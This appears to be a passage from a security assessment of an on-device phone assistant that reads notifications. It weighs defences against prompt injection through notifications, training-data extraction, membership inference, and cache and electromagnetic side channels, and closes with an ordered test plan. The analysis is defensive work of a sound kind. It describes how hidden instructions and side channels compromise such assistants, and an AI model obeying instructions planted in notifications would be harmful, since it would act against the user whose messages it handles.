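The added noise would probably make an adapter trained on only 5,000 messages worse at imitating the user. Removing duplicate messages and replacing account numbers with placeholders would harm the imitation less. Kapelinski and Kreutz discuss both measures, but neither measure guarantees privacy. Removing duplicates would also miss an address that appears in many different messages.

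**The quantisation method** makes no difference to the adapter on this phone, because the adapter stays at 16 bits. To benefit, the developer would have to merge the adapter into the base model and round the result again after each night's training. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's procedure, merging starts from the 16-bit weights, which would take 6 GB for this model. The developer would also have to round to 4 bits, because Kapelinski and Kreutz's 3-billion-parameter LoRA model still output 9% of the secrets when stored in a 5-bit format.

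AWQ's effect on membership inference is harder to judge. In the test where it pushed the planted emails' scores below those of real emails, an attacker who noticed this and reversed the rule would have had an AUC of 78%. This is a reason not to treat AWQ as a defence.

AWQ, which reduces extraction, may also weaken refusals, although Kadadekar and Kaya got different results for it on the same model. It lowers quality modestly at this size, raising perplexity on new emails by 2.2% in Kapelinski and Kreutz's test. A developer would have to measure extraction, refusals and quality on the same version of the model.

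None of the 4-bit methods protects against the side channels. In a model with 3,072 values per row, quantising from 16 bits to 4 shortens each row of the embedding table from 96 cache lines to 24, but every token still has its own row. Gao and colleagues also attacked BitNet, Microsoft's software for 1-bit models. On a small sample, the recovered replies had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 96.1%, and the recovered prompts 76.0%. The prompts fell just below the 77% they count as a success, but the replies leaked almost completely. Weiss and colleagues' attack does not depend on quantisation, because it does not use the embedding table.

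An input filter such as LiteLMGuard helps mainly with openly harmful requests. Training the assistant to ignore any instruction in a notification would address hidden instructions more directly. The developer should also enforce limits on the assistant's actions in ordinary code, so that they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

A filter can also create a side channel, because it is a second model that reads every notification. A 30 MB filter fits inside an app's package, which other Android apps can usually read. A malicious app might therefore watch the filter's embedding table even if the main model's file is private. The app would not see the reply, which helps to put the prompt's words in order. In Gao and colleagues' test, leaving out the reply lowered the character similarity of recovered prompts by 17.1 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a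 phone filter, but storing the filter's file privately would be a simple precaution.

Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that output filters can catch structured identifiers, such as account numbers, but miss rare names and internal project codes. Such a filter could therefore stop some extraction through automatic replies, but would not reliably protect private messages.

**Protected execution**, for example inside TrustZone, has a narrower purpose. Huang and colleagues review 19 such systems and credit each only with preventing model theft. It would stop an attacker from copying this assistant's adapter and testing it elsewhere, but another app could still use the interface, and a sender could still put an instruction in a notification.

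The base model is public, so the developer would mainly need to protect the adapter. At 16 bits, the adapter's 30 million weights take about 60 MB, compared with about 1.7 GB for the 4-bit base model. Huang and colleagues describe a similar design, TEESlice, which keeps small private parts of a model in protected memory and sends most of the public model's work to the graphics processor. It would need further work to support a language model with a personal adapter. The developer could also protect the whole model. *TZ-LLM* does this, which delayed the first token but slowed decoding by only 1.3% to 4.9%.

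Protected memory would block Gao and colleagues' attack if it kept other programs from sharing the embedding table, but this assistant's private app storage already prevents that sharing. Other cache attacks can work without shared memory. Protected memory would not block electromagnetic emissions, since the chip still has to do the same calculations.

**Hiding token probabilities** has almost no downside unless another app needs them, and it also makes adversarial search harder for an attacker who relies on the phone's interface. A determined attacker could instead search on a copy of the public base model. Hiding the probabilities does not stop side-channel attacks, which recover the user's text without using the interface's answers. The electromagnetic attack could even reveal some of the withheld information, because an estimate of the hidden state also yields approximate token scores.

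### Do differential privacy and federated learning stop side channels?

Xu and colleagues call differential privacy one of the most effective defences against side-channel attacks because it "injects noise into the computations", and they write that federated learning will reduce side-channel breaches. But the noise can protect a user's prompt only if it changes something the attacker can observe while the phone processes that prompt.

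Elsewhere in the survey, Xu and colleagues describe adding noise to the gradients during fine-tuning. The cache attack on the prompt works equally well with or without this noise, because the adapter does not change the token numbers or the embedding table. Suppose the assistant receives "Dinner moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" after fine-tuning. If "Sam" is token number 5,000 and each row of the table takes 1,536 bytes, the phone reads the row that starts 7,680,000 bytes into the table, whether or not the training included noise.

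The private adapter would produce slightly different hidden states, so the reply might differ. But the phone would still have to look up each word of that reply, and the attacker would recover the words the user saw. The electromagnetic signal would still vary with the hidden state. An attacker might need to profile the new adapter, but differential privacy does not bound what they could then learn about the prompt.

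When discussing attacks that reconstruct training data, Xu and colleagues also describe adding noise to the model's outputs during inference. The model has already read the prompt by then, so the noise can't hide it. Adding noise to the final scores may change which word the model chooses, but the lookup that turns that word into text still leaks it.

A developer could also add noise to the hidden state just before the final multiplication. The model would then choose its next word from the same noisy state that the attacker is trying to measure. If the noise is small enough for the model to keep choosing sensible words, an attacker who measures that state accurately could probably work out the words too. Masking avoids this problem by cancelling the random part after the multiplication, but it is a different defence from differential privacy.

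The phone could alter the memory accesses by randomly replacing some words in the prompt before the model reads them, so that an attacker sees "Pam" instead of "Sam". But the assistant would also read "Pam" and might draft a reply about the wrong person. Such errors would be a serious drawback for a feature that has to understand messages accurately, and the protection would be limited.

A more useful version of Xu and colleagues' idea would add noise to the memory accesses. For each real token, the phone could also read the rows of randomly chosen decoy tokens. A few decoys would probably not be enough, because an attacker can use a language model to rule out words that make no sense in context. Weiss and colleagues recovered the gist of many replies even though about 500 tokens shared each cache set in one of their models. Reading the whole table for every token would remove the pattern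 completely.

Federated learning changes where training happens and what the phone sends to a server, but not how the phone reads a notification. It helps privacy by keeping the raw messages on the device, but the phone processes the user's old messages again in each training pass. Three passes would give a side-channel attacker three more chances to observe each message.

The papers that Xu and colleagues cite for this advice do not support it. The one cited for differential privacy describes an attack that identifies a model's family from its memory use on an edge device, and the one cited for federated learning is about running language models on trusted serverless platforms. Xu and colleagues have much better grounds for recommending differential privacy against membership inference, because it adds noise to the training process that the attack is meant to reveal information about.

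### An order of work for a small budget

An assessor should start with attacks that are already possible on the phone and checks that need no special equipment. For this assistant, a sensible order would be:

1. **List the inputs and actions.** Record everything the assistant reads, who can write there, and what it can do without the user's approval. If automatic replies are not essential, turn them off before spending money on tests.

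2. **Test hidden instructions on the real phone.** Send about 60 notifications with varied wording to the version that users will get, including its adapter and filters. Count partly completed actions as well as full successes. Even if none succeed, the true success rate for similar messages could still be as high as about 5%.

3. **Call the interface from another app.** Check what it returns, how many requests it accepts and whether it works in the background. Remove token probabilities if no feature needs them, and restrict the interface to approved apps if possible.

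4. **Plant test messages in an adapter.** Write 600 invented messages in the same style, each with a different made-up detail, and use a random half for training. Give the model the opening of each message and see whether it recites the rest. Then use the other half as non-members in a membership test. With 300 non-members, a 1% false positive rate means only three false accusations, so the result will be rough. Repeat some training messages, because users repeat their addresses and phone numbers too.

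5. **Check who can read the files.** Try to open the base model, adapter and filter from another app, and look for copies in backups. A readable adapter matters most for membership inference and extraction. A readable base model or filter matters for cache attacks, even if its weights are public.

6. **Check the conditions for side channels.** Find out whether the processor runs two threads per core, where the embedding lookup happens and whether the phone still gets security updates. This will not prove that the phone is safe, but it can rule out some published attacks without repeating them.

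7. **Leave electromagnetic tests until last.** They need specialist staff and equipment, such as the 4 GHz oscilloscope that Alhalawani and colleagues used. They are worth considering if an attacker might tamper with a user's phone and return it, but for most users the money would be better spent on more tests of hidden instructions.

The assessor should repeat the second and fourth steps whenever the developer changes the model, adapter training or quantisation method, since an update can change the results even if the app looks the same to users.
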